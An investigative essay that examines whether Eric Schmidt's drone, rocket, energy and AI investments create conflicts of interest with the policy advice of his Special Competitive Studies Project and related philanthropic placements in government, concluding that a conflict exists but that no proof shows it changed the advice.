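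Selling at cost leaves little or no profit, but it gave the company a combat record to show other buyers. The US military became a large customer in 2026. In January a joint task force on counter-drone defence agreed to spend $5.2 million on a newer Bumblebee, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems* reports two larger deals. Early in the war with Iran, the Army bought 13,000 of the company's Merops interceptors at roughly $15,000 each, for a total of about $195 million. In May the task force awarded Perennial a three-year, $500 million contract. The contract leaves the quantities open, so the sum is probably a ceiling.

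Schmidt took over the rocket company Relativity Space in 2025 and is its chair and chief executive. Its only rocket to fly failed on its first flight, in March 2023. In June 2026 NASA chose the company to build a Mars orbiter and launch it in 2028 (Kovac 2026, *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*). Accounts differ on who will pay. Space Daily's *In June 2026, Relativity Space — the rocket company Eric Schmidt took over* (2026) describes a philanthropic backer whom the company has not named. NASA has not disclosed how much it will pay, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (Сизов 2026, *NASA обрала ракетну компанію Еріка Шмідта для місії на Марс*). Both accounts could be true if NASA and the donor are sharing the cost.

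Schmidt has also backed companies that develop AI models. Anthropic named him among the investors in its first large funding round in May 2021, while he still chaired the commission. In June 2023, a month after he signed the House form, he joined the first funding round of Mistral, a French developer. The size of these stakes is not public.

Schmidt co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, his newest company. It plans data-centre campuses in West Texas that generate their own power, from natural gas at first and later from wind, sun and perhaps nuclear reactors. Its partner, Texas Pacific Land, owns 882,000 acres there. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reported that Bolt had raised $150 million, apparently including $50 million from Texas Pacific Land. The Real Deal's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt-backed firm teams up with Texas land baron* (2025)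 treats the $50 million as coming on top of the $150 million. Either total is small for a company with a goal of 10 gigawatts, enough to power about 7 million homes.

### The ethics criticism and the project's defence

The project's September 2022 report prompted questions about Schmidt's interests. EE Times, a trade publication for electronics engineers, consulted John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar at Santa Clara University. He said that anyone who advises officials should disclose any private interests related to the advice, "present or future", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*. The centre, where Pelissero works, wrote that Schmidt appeared to have conflicting interests. In his quoted remarks, Pelissero did not accuse Schmidt of breaking the disclosure standard. His mention of future interests is important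 because Schmidt's drone, rocket and energy companies all came after the report.

Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal ethics office, told CNBC that the investments Schmidt made while chairing the commission were "absolutely a conflict of interest", according to the Sherbrooke Record. A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that Schmidt had followed the rules, according to a copy of CNBC's report on Newsio.

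Shaub also objected when Schmidt joined the congressional commission on biotechnology in January 2023, calling the appointment a "potential horror show". The Bull Moose Project points out that Schmidt is a founder of First Spark Ventures, a fund with at least four known biotechnology investments.

Critics object that Schmidt has power over both the project's advice and his own investments. He and his wife sit on the project's board of managers, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*. He also chairs its board of advisers, but a board of managers is normally the one that controls an organisation. The project's defence is that it is a charity with no relationship to his personal investments. This is largely right in a narrow legal sense, because deals between a foundation and its main donor incur tax penalties, but it does not address his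 power over both.

Schmidt's charities and companies also share some administration. Swift Beat's website registration in January 2024 listed the Schmidt Family Foundation's street address and the contact number of an IT manager at Hillspire, according to UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt's Secret 'White Stork' Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*, another copy of a Forbes article. Rich families often run their charities and businesses from one office, and that foundation is not the project's parent. The overlap makes "no relationship" too strong a description of Schmidt's organisations in general, but it is not evidence that anyone at Swift Beat influenced a report.

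The Tech Transparency Project could not find the Special Competitive Studies Project in the public databases of non-profits kept by Virginia and the Internal Revenue Service. This is probably because the project is a limited liability company wholly owned by its parent foundation, and the tax authorities would treat such a company as part of the foundation. The arrangement is lawful, but the project would then file no tax return of its own, and outsiders would see only what the foundation chooses or has to itemise.

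Beyond its link to Schmidt's foundation, the project publishes little that would help a reader judge its chairman's interests. In December 2025, Schmidt's biography on its website still called the project, founded in 2021, "his most recent initiative", although he had since started a drone business and Bolt and taken over Relativity. The biography published by the Milken Institute, a conference organiser, as *Eric Schmidt* opens with his post at Relativity. No published list of his holdings in the fields the project covers has come to light, nor has any rule on when he must stay out of a report.

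### Fellows in government

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had paid the salaries of at least two employees of the White House science office. The office's former general counsel, Rachel Wallace, filed a whistleblower complaint about the potential conflicts of interest.

The arrangement relied on a programme from the 1970s that lets agencies borrow skilled people from universities, local governments and non-profits for a limited time. For-profit companies cannot sponsor people through the programme, and a limited liability company operated Schmidt Futures. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, could sponsor them, and it placed fellows in agencies through the Day One Project, which Schmidt Futures helped fund. Gilman Louie, who had served on Schmidt's AI commission, chaired the federation's board.

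The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows and accused Schmidt of using the programme "to install his allies" across the government. That count probably includes 22 people on the federation's list and two the federation had removed from it. The investigators connected only five fellows directly to Schmidt: the two at the White House, one who also worked for Schmidt Futures, one who advised it and one who had held its fellowship. They acknowledged that one of the two removed from the list had no known link to him.

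Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to the Day One Project. The Tech Transparency Project thought this understated its role because, according to a journal article, Schmidt Futures had "led" the effort to set it up. According to InfluenceWatch's summary of Politico's reporting, a White House spokesperson denied that Schmidt or the federation influenced policy, but White House staff called some of the federation's people "Schmidt fellows".

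This is good evidence that Schmidt paid for access to government, or at least for goodwill there. The evidence that fellows helped his investments is much weaker. In one example, a fellow worked on AI and immigration at an agency that the investigators thought was a customer of Rebellion Defense. They relied on an interview in which one of the company's engineers recalled meeting some of its founders while working with the agency. That does not establish that the company had a contract, let alone that the fellow was involved in one. None of the five is known to have worked for the Special Competitive Studies Project.

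### Conflict, appearance and proof

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes others impartial advice has a private interest that could sway it, even if the advice is honest and correct. An appearance of a conflict is a weaker finding. Under federal ethics rules, it arises when a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question an official's impartiality, and the official may then have to step aside. Those rules do not cover Schmidt's work for the project, but the project offers its advice as a charity acting in the national interest, so readers can fairly expect that advice to be impartial.

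Showing that an interest changed the advice takes more evidence. That evidence might be an early draft that gives different advice, a message asking for a change, or a recommendation that only interested parties support. A widely supported recommendation is weak evidence of bias. If a biased adviser would always recommend buying more drones and an unbiased one would do so nine times in ten, the recommendation raises the odds of bias by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

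The table compares the dates of advice in three fields with the dates of Schmidt's companies.

| Field | Advice before the company | Schmidt's company | Advice since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and autonomous systems | 2021: the commission opposes a ban on autonomous weapons | Drone business, 2023 | January 2025: the project says China leads in commercial drones; June 2025: Schmidt's Expo speech |
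| Space | September 2022: the project sees a modest American lead that China could overturn | Relativity Space, 2025 | October 2026: the project features its work on space |
| Computing and energy | 2021: the commission seeks money for chips and computing; January 2025: the project proposes cheap loans for infrastructure | Bolt, December 2025 | February 2026: the project promotes the Genesis Mission |

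In each field, the advice began before Schmidt had the company. This is evidence against the simplest charge, that he set up the project's advice to serve businesses he already ran. It does not clear him completely, because he had older interests in some of these fields, including Google's parent company and Rebellion Defense, and an adviser may also recommend spending in an industry he expects to enter.

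### Drones

The drone pair is the strongest of the three, because Schmidt personally asked for government money for the industry and his company has since received a great deal of it. DroneXL (2025) described drones as "pivotal to future warfare" in its account of the speech. He has held this view for some time. The Deep Dive cites a Wall Street Journal essay in which he called the kamikaze drone Ukraine's most important innovation, and dates it to 2022, before he founded the company. The essay may be from 2023, since the newspaper published one of his on Ukrainian drone swarms in July of that year.

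Many people without Schmidt's money wanted the same thing. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By then the war in Ukraine had given armies a reason to buy drones. The current administration has gone further with its Drone Dominance Program, which aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported on the plans in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

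Schmidt's competitors also gain from this spending. In the programme's second contest, in 2026, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with drones from 19 companies. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that Perennial came first in long-range attack and Neros in close combat. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies on the two leaderboards. A contest win is a good explanation for a company's orders that does not involve its owner's influence. The Army likewise chose Merops for Europe after its staff watched live demonstrations, according to the U.S. Army.

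The contest's ban on Chinese-made parts may have helped Perennial more than general demand for drones did. Most entrants in the competition, for $300 million of contracts, failed to comply with the ban, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. The project has long warned about dependence on Chinese suppliers, so its advice favours rules like this one. But in December 2019, more than a year before the commission's final report, Congress had already barred the military from buying Chinese drones and many of their main parts.

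The commission's opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons may have mattered less to this business than one would expect. The source close to Perennial told Rozouvan that AI on the Bumblebee identifies possible targets and a human operator chooses among them, and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. If this account is accurate, a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not stop Perennial from selling its products.

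Schmidt has had a clear conflict of interest on military drones since 2023, and it continues because the project still advises on defence. In September 2025, for example, the project's policy and defence heads briefed reporters (Defense Writers Group, 2025). There is no proof that his company changed anything the project recommended.

### Space

The case on space is weaker. In 2022 the project assessed who was ahead in space but did not include it among the six fields it thought would matter most. Schmidt took over Relativity more than two years later, so the project probably did not write that assessment with the company in mind. It has since published a separate report on space.

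More government spending on space would first benefit companies that can already reach orbit, such as SpaceX and Rocket Lab. Relativity would benefit later, if its next rocket works. NASA has bought services from private space companies since the 2000s, long before the project existed, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, strongly supports such partnerships. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the Space Force also published yearly reports on the space industry that called for more use of commercial suppliers.

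The 2022 assessment presents at most an appearance of a conflict of interest, and only in hindsight. Since 2025, Schmidt has had an actual conflict whenever the project recommends spending on rockets or buying more from commercial space companies. Nothing connects the project to NASA's choice of Relativity for the Mars mission.

### Computing and energy

Schmidt makes almost the same argument about energy in his policy advocacy and in his business. In April 2025 he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee about AI's need for electricity. His biography for the hearing, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), listed him as the project's chair. Eight months later he announced Bolt and told Blum that energy was "the main constraint in scaling AI" and that the country had to solve the problem to stay competitive. It is not known whether he was already planning the company when he testified. If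 he was, Pelissero's standard would have required him to tell the committee.

The project's proposal for a national infrastructure bank would suit a company like Bolt, since cheap loans and guarantees matter most to businesses that must spend billions before they have customers. Utilities, gas producers, reactor builders and every other data-centre developer would benefit too. The advice is also common. In December 2024 the Energy Department published a laboratory study finding that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, and both the Biden and Trump administrations offered federal land for them.

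The project's advice on the electricity grid may hurt Bolt. The company's main attraction is that it will generate its own power, so customers will not have to wait years for a grid connection. The project wants the government to shorten those waits, which would make ordinary data centres stronger competitors.

The Genesis Mission, a government programme, is a more direct link. In January 2026 Schmidt named it as a possible customer for Bolt, along with several companies that had sponsored the Expo. In the following months the project promoted the mission, including at the Expo. Bolt is not known to have won any work from the mission, and the project had reason to support a large AI programme anyway. But the project is a charity, and it could easily have mentioned each time that its chairman had named the mission as a possible customer.

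These causes had many other backers, as the example of computing chips shows. The investments of Schmidt's foundations stood to gain from the CHIPS Act, but so did the whole chip industry, which lobbied for itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *American Semiconductor Research* (2022), written with the Boston Consulting Group, made the case for chip research two months after the act became law. Because the association has its own interest in the matter, its agreement shows that the advice was popular but doesn't show that it was disinterested.

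### Advice against Schmidt's interests

Some of the project's advice would have cost Schmidt money. Export controls reduce the sales of American chip companies, including Nvidia, whose shares one of his foundations has held. They also did not help his foundation's Hillhouse investment in China. In the January 2025 memo, the project called for mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers, which would raise costs at companies he has backed. It also proposed a government computing cluster near Washington, which would have competed with private data centres for chips and staff.

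The project's record on regulation is mixed. In an early blog post, as EPIC noted, it attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". That view suited any investor in AI, but by 2023 the project favoured a central AI authority in the longer term.

Schmidt's writing does not always favour his companies either. In March 2025 he and his co-authors opposed a crash programme for superintelligence, which would have needed enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. They also proposed inspections that owners of large data centres would probably dislike. Their advice to build such centres far from cities fits Bolt's plans for rural West Texas, but this is probably a coincidence, since cheap gas and empty land are reason enough to build there.

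The project's advice sometimes hurts Schmidt's investments, so it is hard to explain as a plan to enrich him, but he still has a conflict of interest. He could be impartial about chips and still be too ready to believe that the country needs more drones. The evidence indicates a continuing conflict, strongest on drones and energy, but does not prove that it changed the project's advice. The project's drafts and internal messages might show whether it did, but the project is a private foundation and does not have to release them.
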